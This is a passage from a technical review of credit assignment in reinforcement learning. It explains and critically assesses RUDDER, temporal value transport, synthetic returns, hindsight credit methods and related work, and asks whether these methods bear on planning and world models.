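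Which account is right has limited bearing on the relation between credit assignment and planning. Both describe learning from a reward that has already come, and neither explains how an animal chooses in a situation it hasn't met. Rats that stop pressing a lever for devalued food, and people in the two-step task, use knowledge of what leads to what even though their brains also have traces, so having traces has not made planning unnecessary. But measured traces mostly last seconds, and animals' surroundings change, so stored values soon go out of date. Evidence from brains therefore can't show how much planning would remain in a learner whose credit assignment was nearly perfect and whose tasks stayed the same.

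## RUDDER and return decomposition, from 2018

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) derived an exact definition of perfect credit assignment for tasks that give a single reward at the end, and built a program that approximates it. RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", leaves the task as it is but changes when the rewards arrive, so that an action gets its reward as soon as the agent takes it.

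The RUDDER paper opens with the example of a watch repairer deciding whether it pays to repair a certain brand. The repairer knows the selling price, but the repair and delivery costs vary. The delivery costs also come later and depend partly on the weather. If the repairer adds the brand's average delivery cost to the bill at the time of the repair, what remains of the later costs averages zero. The repairer can then average over past repairs to see whether the brand is worth repairing.

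### Moving rewards without changing the best policy

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Such processes therefore have the same optimal policies. Reward redistribution produces a return-equivalent process by spreading each episode's total reward over its steps. Even a useless redistribution preserves the optimal policies. For example, a program could give the reward of 10 for the key at step 57, and taking the key would still be optimal, but the agent would still face a long delay.

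A useful redistribution leaves nothing to wait for. Let r′_t be the redistributed reward at step t, and let κ_t be the expected sum of all redistributed rewards after step t, given the state and action at t. The new action value is

q′(s_t, a_t) = E[r′_t | s_t, a_t] + κ_t.

A redistribution is optimal if κ_t is always zero. The agent can then learn q′ by averaging immediate rewards, without bootstrapping and without noise from later events. The main theorem shows that a redistribution is optimal exactly when

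E[r′_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t, a_t] = q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}),

where q is the action value in the original task under the agent's current policy, and the q before the first step counts as zero. Each step's reward is therefore the change in the expected return at that step.

The proof uses the fact that the original task gives no reward before the end. This makes q(s_t, a_t) the average of q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) over the possible next states and actions, so the expected difference between them is zero. The same holds for all later differences, so κ_t = 0. Conversely, if κ_t is always zero, the rewards up to step t must add up to q(s_t, a_t), so each new reward must equal the change in q.

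Sutton's weather forecaster used the same kind of difference to correct Monday's forecast, whereas RUDDER uses it as a reward for what the agent did on Tuesday.

The redistributed rewards depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. The standard model of a task, the Markov decision process, doesn't allow that, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a wider class in which only the transitions between states have to be Markov. The Bellman equation doesn't hold in general for this class, but the agent can still rank actions by their average redistributed reward. For action a in state s, this average is q(s, a) − ψ(s), where ψ(s) is the average of the previous action value over all the ways of reaching s. Since ψ(s) is the same for every action in s, subtracting it doesn't change the ranking.

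### The key without apples

In the key example without apples, the agent takes the key half the time, so the expected return is 5 until step 3. Taking the key raises it to 10, leaving the key lowers it to 0, and nothing after that changes it.

| Step | Expected return, key taken | Reward, key taken | Expected return, key left | Reward, key left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +5 | 5 | +5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
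| 3 | 10 | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| 4 to 100 | 10 | 0 each | 0 | 0 each |
| Total | | 10 | | 0 |

The agent now has to compare +5 with −5 at step 3. One episode of each kind is enough for this, however long the delay.

The right rewards depend on what the agent does later. Suppose it also has to open a door at step 90 to get the 10, but so far it opens the door only half the time. The expected return is then 2.5 at the start and 5 after taking the key, so step 3 receives +2.5 if the agent takes the key and −2.5 if it doesn't. Opening the door with the key earns another +5. Once the agent always opens the door, taking the key earns +5 and opening the door earns nothing, because the expected return already includes the reward for opening it. RUDDER therefore has to keep adjusting the redistribution as the policy improves.

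### A network that predicts the return

The theorem has an obvious problem because the optimal rewards are differences of action values, which the agent was already trying to learn.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues get around this by treating the problem as pattern recognition. They train a separate network on complete episodes, with ordinary supervised learning, to predict the episodes' returns. The network's prediction after step t, g_t, replaces q(s_t, a_t), and the redistributed reward is g_t − g_{t−1}. They call this return decomposition. The training target is always a return that the agent actually received, so errors don't pass from one estimate to the next as they do in bootstrapping.

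With the apples back in the example, the expected return at the start is 245. A perfect predictor would give +2.5 for each apple collected, −2.5 for each one missed, and still +5 or −5 at step 3. The apples no longer affect the comparison, but the predictor first has to learn their value. If the return is modeled as a constant plus one amount for the key and another for each apple, there are three unknowns, and three episodes can be enough to solve for them. A model that gives apples a separate value at each of the 96 steps has 98 unknowns and needs at least 98 episodes, about as many as the 96 for simple averaging. The first model needs fewer episodes because it treats an apple at step 10 and an apple at step 80 as the same kind of event.

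RUDDER's predictor is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose memory cells can hold information for many steps. A network without memory would have to predict the return from each state alone, and every fluctuation in its predictions would become a false reward. An LSTM tends to change its memory only when something relevant happens, so its consecutive predictions share most of their errors, and these shared errors cancel when RUDDER subtracts one prediction from the next.

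Even an LSTM can assign credit to the wrong step. If the agent visibly holds the key at step 100, the network can predict the return from that last observation and ignore step 3. The prediction then jumps at the end, so the reward stays there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. They address it by giving the network the differences between consecutive states and actions. Picking up the key produces a difference only at step 3, so the network has to detect it then and store it. In Atari games, the input was the pixel-by-pixel difference between two frames, together with the current frame.

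Finally, the program adds a correction R − g_T, where R is the actual return and g_T is the last prediction. This makes the redistributed rewards sum to R even when the predictor is wrong. If the predictor assigns 3 to an irrelevant action, the correction subtracts 3 at the end. A learner that counts later rewards includes both, so the error only slows its learning, but a learner that uses only immediate rewards would overvalue the action. For that reason, some versions of RUDDER also estimate κ_t and use it to correct the action values.

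### What delay does to the older methods

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also analysed how delay affects the two usual ways of estimating action values. Monte Carlo learning averages the complete returns that followed an action. Its estimates have no bias, but without discounting, the variance of a return is

V(s, a) = Var[r | s, a] + Var[q(s′, a′) | s, a] + E[V(s′, a′) | s, a].

The last term carries all later randomness backwards. In the key example, the noise of all 96 apples reaches step 3. A random event adds noise to the estimates of all the states that can lead to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of affected estimates grows exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once the noise has reached nearly all the states.

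TD learning avoids the last term by using a stored estimate in place of the actual future, but it takes on that estimate's bias. The proof that TD learning corrects this bias exponentially slowly relies on the first update being small. As in the key example with λ = 0, the learner multiplies the reward by the step size α once for every update that carries it back.

However, later updates are larger, so the size of the first update is a poor guide to the total time. On a fixed chain of states without noise, the share of the reward that has travelled back k updates after n episodes equals the probability of at least k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. Half of the reward has arrived after about k/α episodes. For the key, with 98 updates and α = 0.1, that takes about 980 episodes. Learning is slow, but the number of episodes grows only in proportion to the delay.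 Arjona-Medina and colleagues address the harder case, where the agent takes different routes at random.

### Three artificial tasks

The 2018 RUDDER paper tests the method on tasks small enough for a table of action values. In The Choice, the agent's first action leads to one of two groups of states with different average returns. The agent then moves at random and receives all its rewards as one sum at the end. The results table gives the number of episodes each method needed, averaged over 100 runs.

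| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's time hardly changes with the delay, as the theory predicts. When the delay triples from 10 to 30, Monte Carlo takes 3.8 times as long and Q-learning 4.6 times as long. Both times grow only somewhat faster than the delay, so these figures don't support Arjona-Medina and colleagues' description of RUDDER's advantage over the other methods as exponential.

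In Trace-Back, the agent has to move up and then right. It loses 50 immediately but gains 150 at the end, whereas any other pair of moves earns only 50. With a delay of 6, RUDDER needed about 1,000 episodes and Q-learning with traces needed 14,720. With a delay of 20, RUDDER needed only about 1,100, while Q-learning needed 186,874. The researchers also tried reward shaping, which adds extra rewards but leaves the delayed reward in place. They based the extra rewards on RUDDER's LSTM, and the best version still took 35,852 episodes at a delay of 20. They left out Monte Carlo learning, which they say solves this task very fast.

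The remaining task compares RUDDER with a planning method, Monte Carlo tree search, as well as with Q-learning and Monte Carlo learning. In a 31-by-31 grid, the agent can run away from a time bomb for small immediate rewards, or walk to the bomb and defuse it for a 50% chance of a large reward at the end. RUDDER learned faster than all three methods at every delay tested.

The tree search was a weak planner, though. It estimated the value of each position it added to its tree from 100 simulated episodes with random moves. When the bomb is 30 squares away and the episode has 45 steps, random moves almost never reach it, so these simulations contain hardly any information about the late reward. AlphaGo Zero's search uses a trained network for this estimate instead. For another test in the same grid, Arjona-Medina and colleagues computed the exact action values of a fixed policy by working backwards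 from the last step. A planner can find the best policy with the same kind of calculation. With 961 squares, 45 steps, four moves and two cases for whether the agent has visited the bomb, this would take about 346,000 evaluations and no trial episodes. The tree search experiment therefore shows that search with random simulations handles late rewards badly, but it is little evidence about planning in general.

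It may also make RUDDER seem to learn faster than it does. According to the main text, RUDDER used an LSTM in all three tasks, but according to the appendix, it used the optimal redistribution in the grid task. If so, its learning time there leaves out the time needed to find that redistribution.

### Atari games and RUDDER's limits

For a harder test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy gradient method, and trained it on 52 Atari games. They tuned the settings for PPO alone and used them both with and without RUDDER. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and PPO in 20. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score in 29 games and PPO in 23.

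These margins are small. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would come up about one time in eight, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time. But most Atari games don't have long delays, so RUDDER has little to improve in them. The researchers selected four games that do (Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest) and report that RUDDER scored considerably higher than PPO. In Bowling, the reward comes at the end of the episode, and RUDDER moved it to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins.

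According to the RUDDER paper, the method should be of little use when rewards aren't delayed, because training the LSTM takes extra time. RUDDER also has trouble with very long sequences, and for the Atari games the LSTM was trained on pieces of 500 frames. Errors in the LSTM's predictions can create spurious rewards that disturb learning. The theorems guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, but not that the agent will find it.

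### Other ways to divide a return

Later researchers kept the aim of redistribution but replaced the LSTM or changed what it predicts. Align-RUDDER, which Vihang Patil and colleagues introduced in 2020, is meant for tasks where the agent would almost never reach the reward by exploring. It starts from a few successful demonstrations and aligns them using a technique biologists use to compare DNA or protein sequences. The events the demonstrations share form a template, and the agent gets a reward whenever its episode matches more of the template. In Minecraft, an agent trained this way mined a diamond, though not often.

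Other methods construct a reward function r̂(s, a) whose values add up to the return of each episode. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes several of these. One fits r̂ by least squares over all the steps of an episode. Another divides the return equally among the steps. Randomized return decomposition lies between them. It fits the return using the rewards from a random selection of steps, which takes less computation but gives a rougher estimate.

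Dividing the return equally among the steps does little to help the agent learn to take the key. In an episode of 100 steps, it shrinks the average difference between taking and leaving the key from 10 to 0.1, but it shrinks the noise from the apples by the same factor, so an agent that compares only the rewards at step 3 still needs 48 episodes per choice. Least squares can do better by assigning the 10 to taking the key. But if the key stays visible, assigning the 10 to "step 100 with the key" fits the returns equally well, which brings back the explaining-away problem.

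Lin and colleagues argue that RUDDER concentrates on predicting the return and pays too little attention to how it divides it. Their own method, Diaster, cuts each episode into two parts at a random point and trains a recurrent network to give the parts rewards that add up to the return. If R̂ is the reward for a part, the credit for step t is

R̂(steps 1 to t) − R̂(steps 1 to t − 1).

A second network averages this credit over the histories that lead to the same state. In the key example without apples, Diaster could give 10 to any part in which the agent takes the key and 0 to all other parts. Step 3 would then receive 10 or 0, whereas RUDDER gives it +5 or −5. The two actions differ by 10 in both methods. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the fit is good, Diaster's action values differ from the true ones by an amount that depends almost entirely on the state. They report that Diaster learned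 faster and reached better results than earlier decomposition methods in simulated robot and maze tasks.

Researchers still compare new methods with RUDDER. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, tested it on a version of the watch-repair problem with four brands, two of them worth repairing, and a delay of 50 steps. RUDDER needed 3,327 episodes on average to make the right choice 95 percent of the time, while Selvakumar's method needed 1,532. The method first tests which parts of the state change more often after one action than after the other, then averages complete returns for each brand and action, ignoring parts of the state that vary at random.

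The method correctly identified the role of every part of the state in all 20 runs, but the difference in speed is harder to interpret. The method tries each action at least 60 times per brand, and Selvakumar measured success over the last 750 episodes, so it could hardly have finished before about episode 1,150. In 19 of 20 runs it finished between episodes 1,196 and 1,221, about as early as those settings allowed. RUDDER's time also depends on settings, such as training its LSTM only once every 25 episodes, and the implementation was Selvakumar's own. Moreover, averaging complete returns for a single decision is Monte Carlo learning, and the comparison includes no plain Monte Carlo learner to show how much the test of the state added. (A later section covers RREDCoT, which applies redistribution to the text that reasoning models write.)

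### Where the computation takes place

RUDDER normally uses its predictor only during training. When the trained agent acts, its policy network or table of action values chooses the actions, and a programmer could delete the LSTM without changing the agent's behaviour. In the Atari version, the LSTM received visual features from the policy network, but its training did not change that network's weights. The policy learned from the LSTM only through the rewards. (Temporal value transport, in the next section, relies on the agent's own memory instead.)

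RUDDER therefore does much of its evaluation of actions after each episode, using an auxiliary LSTM. The LSTM processes the record of one episode without generating or comparing alternatives, so this isn't search. A programmer could have it predict the return for each available action at decision time and compare the predictions, but it would then be serving as an ordinary action-value function.

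With an optimal redistribution, the agent faces a contextual bandit problem, in which it only has to pick the action with the highest average immediate reward in its current state. In the key example, the agent doesn't need to look ahead. It still takes the key when trained only on immediate rewards, because the predictor has moved the value of step 100 to step 3.

The maze with changing walls is different, because even a perfectly placed reward for a left turn comes only after the agent has made the turn. More generally, return-equivalent redistribution leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so it can't make them simpler to compute. If the best policy for a varied set of mazes requires search, it still requires search when the rewards are immediate. Redistribution can only change how easily training finds that policy, and a clearer signal might help a network learn to search as much as it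 helps it learn habits. RUDDER's artificial tasks can't show whether it does, because each has the same layout in every episode and a table of stored values can solve it.

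## Credit assignment through memory and attention, from 2018

RUDDER trains a separate network to find the step that earned a late reward. An agent with a memory may already do part of that work, because predicting a reward often means looking up the earlier event that decides it. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) builds on this observation with a method called temporal value transport (TVT). When the agent strongly recalls an earlier step, TVT gives that step a share of the value the agent now expects.

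### From a memory to a reward

At each step, the agent compresses what it sees, its last action and its last reward into a list of numbers, z_t, and writes it to row t of a memory. The memory is empty at the start of every episode. To read from it, a recurrent network produces a search key and a read strength β. The agent compares the key with the stored rows, keeps the best matches and gives each of them the weight

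w[n] = exp(β·c[n]) / Σ_m exp(β·c[m]),

where c[n] is the similarity between the key and row n. The read returns the average of these rows under the weights. With β near zero it blends them all, while a large β puts nearly all the weight on the best match. The policy and the value function both use the result, and training adjusts the keys and strengths to improve the agent's predictions and choices. No programmer specifies what the agent should look up.

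TVT works on the record of a finished episode. It finds the stretches where β was above a threshold and picks the step t′ with the strongest read in each. It then changes the rewards of earlier steps:

r_t ← r_t + ρ·w_{t′}[t]·v_{t′+1}, for every t < t′ − 1/(1 − γ).

Here ρ is a transport factor, and v_{t′+1} is the value the agent predicted one step after the read, the first prediction that could use what it recalled. Steps fewer than 1/(1 − γ) steps before the read get no added reward, since discounted learning can already assign them credit. The agent then learns from the modified rewards as usual. A small penalty on strong reads discourages unnecessary ones.

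In the example with the key, suppose the agent reads its memory at step 99, puts a weight of 0.8 on step 3, and predicts a value of 10 for step 100. With a transport factor of 0.9, step 3 receives 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. If the agent left the key behind, it predicts 0 and step 3 receives nothing.

The 7.2 doesn't shrink as the wait gets longer, so the agent can discount heavily to reduce the noise from the apples. With γ = 0.96, the apples after step 3 contribute a standard deviation of about 8.6 to the discounted return, down from 24.5. The agent then needs about 11 episodes per choice to tell the two choices apart, compared with 48 without discounting. With the same discounting but no transport, it would need about 16,000, because the final reward of 10 would be worth only 0.19 at step 3. These figures assume that the agent already recalls the right step, which it also has to learn. In Hung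 and colleagues' account, the agent first picks up the key by chance in a few episodes. It learns to recall the pickup at the door because this improves its reward prediction, and from then on each recall sends value back to the pickup.

### Measuring the noise from apples

The tasks in Hung and colleagues' paper resemble the key example. In phase 1, the agent can do something useful but earns nothing for it. In phase 2, it collects apples for 30 seconds. In phase 3, it can earn a reward that depends on what it did in phase 1.

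To measure the harm done by the apples, Hung and colleagues consider Δθ, the change that one episode makes to the policy's weights through its actions in phase 1. Without discounting, the signal-to-noise ratio of this change is approximately

SNR ≈ ‖E[Δθ]‖² / ( Var[Σ r_t in phase 2]·C(θ) + Var[Δθ | no phase 2] ).

The numerator is the squared length of the average change. C(θ) depends on the policy but not on the rewards, and the last term is the noise that would remain without the apples. Averaging over S independent episodes multiplies the ratio by S.

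In the key example, a policy with a single weight θ takes the key with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0. If the learner subtracts the average return from each return, the average change is 2.5 and C(θ) is 1/4. All the noise then comes from the apples, so the ratio for one episode is 2.5²/(600 × 1/4) = 1/24. The average lies two standard errors from zero when the ratio reaches 4, which takes 96 episodes. Comparing average returns directly also takes 96 episodes, so the policy gradient does not reduce the number needed.

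### Five tasks

Hung and colleagues tested TVT in three-dimensional rooms that the agent sees in first person. The agent takes 15 steps per second, so the apple phase lasts 450 steps. They compared it with the same memory agent without TVT and with two simpler agents, one that had no external memory and one that had a memory but wasn't trained to reconstruct its observations from z_t.

In Passive Visual Match, the agent starts facing a coloured square. After the apple-collecting phase, it must choose the same colour from four squares, for 10 points if right and 1 if wrong. Guessing earns 3.25 on average. The full memory agent learned this without TVT, and the number of episodes it needed hardly changed as the wait grew from 0 to 60 seconds. The control without an external memory did no better than guessing. The task needs long memory but not long-range credit assignment, because the agent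 sees the first square without having to act and makes its only choice just before the reward, so even γ = 0.96 was enough.

In Active Visual Match, the agent has five seconds to find the square, which is hidden somewhere in two connected rooms. When apples were worth nothing, the memory agent learned to look for the square if it discounted very little. When apples were worth 5, with a total variance of 630, no agent without TVT learned to do this. The memory agent with γ = 0.96 scored about 4.5, about what it would score if it saw the square by chance in just under a fifth of episodes and guessed in the rest. With TVT, the agent looked for the square reliably, and it learned faster than the agents without TVT did when apples were worth nothing.

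In Key-to-Door, the agent has to pick up a key in phase 1 to open a door in phase 3 and earn 10 points. The best policy in phase 3 is to walk to the door whether or not the agent has the key, so it needs no memory of phase 1. Predicting the reward does require that memory, and the memory reads used for this prediction were enough for TVT to assign credit to the pickup. The other agents didn't learn to pick up the key reliably, although the control without an external memory could learn it when the apple rewards varied little and it used no discounting. In the journal version, Hung and colleagues (2019) report that the returns TVT used for phase 1 had nearly a hundred times less variance than undiscounted returns from the same episodes.

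Key-to-Door-to-Match chains two such delays. The agent fetches a key, collects apples, opens a door to see a coloured square, collects more apples, and then has to choose the matching colour. TVT can send value from the final choice back to the step where the agent saw the square, and from there to the step where it picked up the key. If each read put all its weight on the right step, a value of 10 would arrive at the square as 9 and at the key as 8.1. The agent with TVT solved the task. The other agents guessed in the last phase and didn't go after the key.

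In the Latent Information Acquisition task, the agent starts in a room with three unfamiliar objects. Touching one produces a green or red flash but no reward. After the apple-collecting phase, the same objects reappear in new places. Touching an object that flashed green now earns 20 points, and touching one that flashed red loses 10. Agents without TVT touched about one object in phase 1 and took all three in phase 3, for an average of 15 points. With TVT, the agent learned to search the places where objects could be in phase 1, usually touched all three, and later told good objects from bad ones.

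Training can produce the sweep without any lookahead by the agent, although the sweep looks like planning because it gathers information that is useful only half a minute later. Touching an object makes a later recall more useful, the recall coincides with a higher predicted value, and TVT passes that value back to the touch. Wang and colleagues' network learned to pull the low-reward eleventh arm for a similar reason.

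### Wrong links and missing links

A strong memory read shows what helped the agent predict a reward, which may not be what caused it. Confusing the two can do more harm in TVT than in RUDDER. RUDDER's return-equivalent redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged, but TVT adds reward to early steps without subtracting any later, so a false link can teach the agent to repeat a useless action. Even in Active Visual Match, where the links were right, the agent's predicted values in phase 1 exceeded the discounted rewards that followed.

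Hung and colleagues tested whether TVT hurts performance on standard tasks that don't need long-range credit. It did about as well as the memory agent alone on many of them and slightly worse on one, where the agent has to learn which direction goes with each picture. Memory is useful in that task, but the rewards come soon, so the transported value only biases learning.

TVT can also miss a link between an action and a later reward. If the agent could still see the key at step 99, it could predict the reward of 10 without recalling step 3, and TVT would send no value back to that step. RUDDER has the same explaining-away problem. The Key-to-Door task avoids it because the key disappears when the agent picks it up. TVT also can't help until the agent has received a reward. According to the 2019 version of the paper, the mechanism never triggered in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where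 the agent must stumble on a long sequence of actions before it gets any reward.

### Sending gradients, rewards or probabilities

Other methods also connect distant steps directly but pass different signals between them. Sparse Attentive Backtracking passes gradients. The usual way to train a recurrent network is backpropagation through time, which works out how each past computation affected an error by going back through every step in between. This takes a lot of computation over long sequences, so programmers often stop after a fixed number of steps, and the network then learns nothing about earlier ones. The 2017 version of *Sparse Attentive Backtracking* compares its method to a driver discovering a wrong turn several miles later and thinking straight back to the junction, without replaying the drive.

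*Sparse Attentive Backtracking* (Ke, Goyal and colleagues, 2018) gave an LSTM access to a store of its own past states. At each step, the network attends to a few of them and adds them to its present state. During training, the gradient goes back to those states and through a handful of steps before each. In one test, networks trained to copy ten digits after a wait of 100 steps were tested with a wait of 5,000. This network got 41 percent of the digits right, while an ordinary LSTM got 12 percent, no better than chance. Restricting attention to a few states also improved accuracy. A version that attended to all of them, with gradients cut off after five steps, got 40.5 percent on a copying test where sparse versions with five or ten recalled states got over 98 percent.

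These were supervised tasks, in which the network learns from correct answers. Hung and colleagues object that sending gradients to past states would not train a policy's choice of actions. Such a gradient can teach the network to store the colour of a square it saw, but not to go looking for the square. The two kinds of credit are therefore complementary for an agent.

Synthetic Returns sends a learned reward. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, train an extra network to explain each reward as a sum of contributions from past states:

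r_t ≈ g(s_t)·[c(s_0) + … + c(s_{t−1})] + b(s_t).

The term b(s_t) accounts for the reward explained by the present state alone, and the gate g(s_t), between 0 and 1, sets how much the past contributes. The program then adds c(s_t), times a constant, to the agent's reward as soon as the agent enters s_t. In the key example, b can account for the apples, while the gate opens only at step 100 and c comes to assign 10 to taking the key. As with TVT, this works only if the key is out of sight at step 100.

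Raposo and colleagues tested synthetic returns on Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch 20 balls and receives all its points at the end. Their agent learned to catch every ball within 60 million steps. Without synthetic returns, the same agent averaged 13 catches after 200 million steps. The added reward spiked whenever the agent caught a ball. In the Atari game Skiing, their agent reached human performance with 25 times fewer steps than Agent57, the previous record holder, although this compares each agent's best run. The method assumes that past states contribute to only one later state, which they say holds for many tasks but not all.

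SECRET, which Johan Ferret and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a transformer, a network built on attention. The transformer learns from recorded episodes to predict rewards, and its attention to an earlier step determines how much credit that step gets. SECRET's main result was that credit learned in one environment sped up learning in related ones. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, place it among methods that use transformers for return redistribution.

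Hindsight credit assignment, from Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2019, compares probabilities. It learns h(a | s, outcome), the probability that the agent took action a in state s given what happened later, and multiplies the reward of that outcome by

h(a | s, outcome)/π(a | s) − 1.

If the reward of 10 always follows the key and the agent takes the key half the time, this factor is 1/½ − 1 = 1 for taking it and 0/½ − 1 = −1 for leaving it. One rewarded episode therefore teaches the agent about both actions. For an apple the factor is ½/½ − 1 = 0, so the apples disappear from the calculation. In one of Harutyunyan and colleagues' tests, a first choice determines the final reward, but the states in between look the same either way. Ordinary bootstrapping learned nothing there, while hindsight credit learned the right choice. (The next section asks whether h amounts to a backward model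 of the world.)

The factor depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is the whole later state and the key stays visible, then "an apple at step 40 with the key in hand" occurs only after the agent takes the key. The factor becomes 1 for every such apple, and all the noise returns. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues pointed out this weakness in 2023. Their method, COCOA, estimates how much more likely the action makes the reward itself or, as Selvakumar describes it, a learned representation of the rewarding event. Apples collected with and without the key then count as the same outcome, so their factor returns to zero. In a simplified key-and-door task, COCOA gave less noisy gradients than the older method and learned better.

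### Long memory without long credit

Transformers look well suited to long delays, because attention can directly connect any two steps in the agent's input. Ni and colleagues tested whether this helps with memory, credit assignment or both. Because many existing tasks mix the two, the researchers first defined a length for each. A policy's memory length is the number of recent steps it needs to choose its actions. The credit assignment length is the smallest n for which the best action brings in more reward over the next n steps than any worse action. For taking the key, n is 98 with or without apples, because the definition uses expected rewards and ignores noise.

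The main tests use a T-shaped maze. One end of a corridor has an "oracle", where the agent sees which of two goals at the other end is correct. In the passive version, the agent starts at the oracle and only has to remember what it saw. In the active version, it starts one step to the right, so it must first step left to see the correct goal. In both versions, small penalties for delays on the way to the goals keep exploration easy.

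| Task | Memory the best policy needs | Memory needed to predict rewards and observations | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | Whole episode | Whole episode | 1 step |
| Active T-Maze | Whole episode | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| Key-to-Door | Short | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| Catch with delayed rewards | At most 1 step | Whole episode | Whole episode |

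In the passive maze, agents with transformers succeeded at every length up to 1,500 steps, while agents with LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. The transformers had more than enough memory for that length and reached the far end of the corridor, so they failed because they didn't assign credit to the single leftward step at the start. Results on Key-to-Door were similar.

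At lengths around 100, transformers did better than LSTMs on both tasks, and extra layers helped further, so Ni and colleagues' conclusion that transformers don't improve credit assignment applies only to long delays. Transformers probably don't help there because attention carries information forward across the whole episode at once, but temporal-difference learning still carries value back one step at a time. TVT uses attention in both directions. Ni and colleagues also tested only small networks, trained for at most 10 million steps with temporal-difference methods, so their results are little evidence about large language models trained in other ways.

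Retrieval-based credit has since reached language models. Selvakumar trained a language model to complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and bookmarked every action that changed the state of an app. The program retrieved bookmarks by similarity, gave those turns extra credit, and blended this with a single score for the whole episode. The success rate was 45.8 percent, against 35.4 percent with the single score alone. Selvakumar ran each method only once, for lack of computing power, and presents this as a demonstration, not as confirmation. The rates would fit 22 and 17 successes in 48 tasks, a difference that could easily be luck. A fixed rule also chose the bookmarks, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned which moments mattered. (A later section covers other finer-grained credit for language agents.)

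### Recall during learning and during action

Synthetic Returns, SECRET, hindsight credit and COCOA use their extra networks to compute a training signal, so these networks can be deleted after training, like RUDDER's LSTM. TVT also stops changing the rewards when training ends, but its memory remains part of the agent. Whether the agent still needs that memory depends on the task. In Active Visual Match, it has to recall the colour to choose correctly. In Key-to-Door, it recalls the key only to predict a reward, and the table shows that a policy with a short memory would act just as well. Cutting the connection to the memory might still disrupt the policy network, which takes the recalled information as input, but a smaller network without long-term memory could in principle learn to imitate it.

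Such a memory isn't a planner, because reading it only retrieves something that already happened in the same episode. The agent has no built-in way to look up what followed a remembered event, and it can't look up earlier episodes. It doesn't need to do either in Hung and colleagues' tasks, where, for example, an agent that recalls a red square can pick the red square by a fixed rule.

The memory stores much of what a search would use. Each row describes a moment and includes the action that led to it, so two neighbouring rows record what an action did. An agent that learned to find a similar past moment and then read the next row would have a rough one-step prediction. In a maze whose walls change every episode, a planner would need to remember the walls to work out a route. Value transport can reward the agent for exploring such a maze, and gradients through recalled states can train it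 to store what it finds. Both would train parts of a search before the agent could search, so better credit assignment could make planning easier to learn. Training might not combine those parts into a search, though, and tasks that a fixed rule can solve provide no incentive to do so.

Hung and colleagues don't present TVT as a replacement for planning. They call it a heuristic and note that it learns slowly, whereas people can sometimes quickly discover a connection across a long interval. They suggest that human thought relies more on models of the world than TVT and other current agents do. They expect a full account of how people assign credit over long delays to include planning, reasoning and language.

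## Whether networks that assign credit contain world models, from 2019

To plan, an agent has to predict the effects of its actions. RUDDER's LSTM, the memory in temporal value transport and the probabilities in hindsight credit assignment all encode some learned knowledge of the environment, which is used to assign credit. If that knowledge amounts to a world model, better credit assignment might give a network part of what it needs for planning.

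### What a return predictor has to know

A network given a completed episode can predict its return after learning very little. In the key example, it needs to have learned only that an apple is worth 5 and that the key brings 10. It can then predict the return by counting these items, without having learned which events follow which.

A network that sees only the beginning of an episode has to predict future reward. Just after the agent takes the key, the correct prediction is 250, of which 240 comes from the 96 apple steps ahead. The prediction would also be 250 if 48 apples were certain, or if a single reward of 240 came at step 50. The network needs only the average future reward, whereas a network that predicts the next state needs a probability for everything that could happen next.

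Two worlds can work differently even when every correct return prediction is the same in both. Suppose a button takes the agent to room X, Y or Z, where the episode ends with a reward of 0, 5 or 10, respectively. In one world the button always leads to Y, and in the other it leads to X or Z with equal probability. In both worlds, the correct prediction is 5 after pressing the button and 0, 5 and 10 in the three rooms. A network that has learned these four numbers makes no errors in either world, but nobody could work out from them where the button leads.

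Predicting the return from a partial episode does require information about the present state. If the key is out of sight at step 50, the network can predict the return correctly only if it has stored whether the agent took the key.

### The part of the dynamics that values keep

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which models of an environment are interchangeable for a planner that uses values. For a policy π and any function v of the states, one backup gives

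T_π v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)·[ r(s, a) + γ·Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a)·v(s′) ].

Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same T_π v for every policy π and function v in those sets. If the rewards are known, a model only has to predict each function's average over the next states correctly. In the button example, the rooms' average value is 5 for any probabilities of the form t, 1 − 2t and t for X, Y and Z.

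A second reward function that gives 1 in Y and 0 elsewhere has an average of 1 − 2t after the button, which is 1 in one world and 0 in the other. A network that correctly predicts the returns under both reward functions therefore has to distinguish the two worlds.

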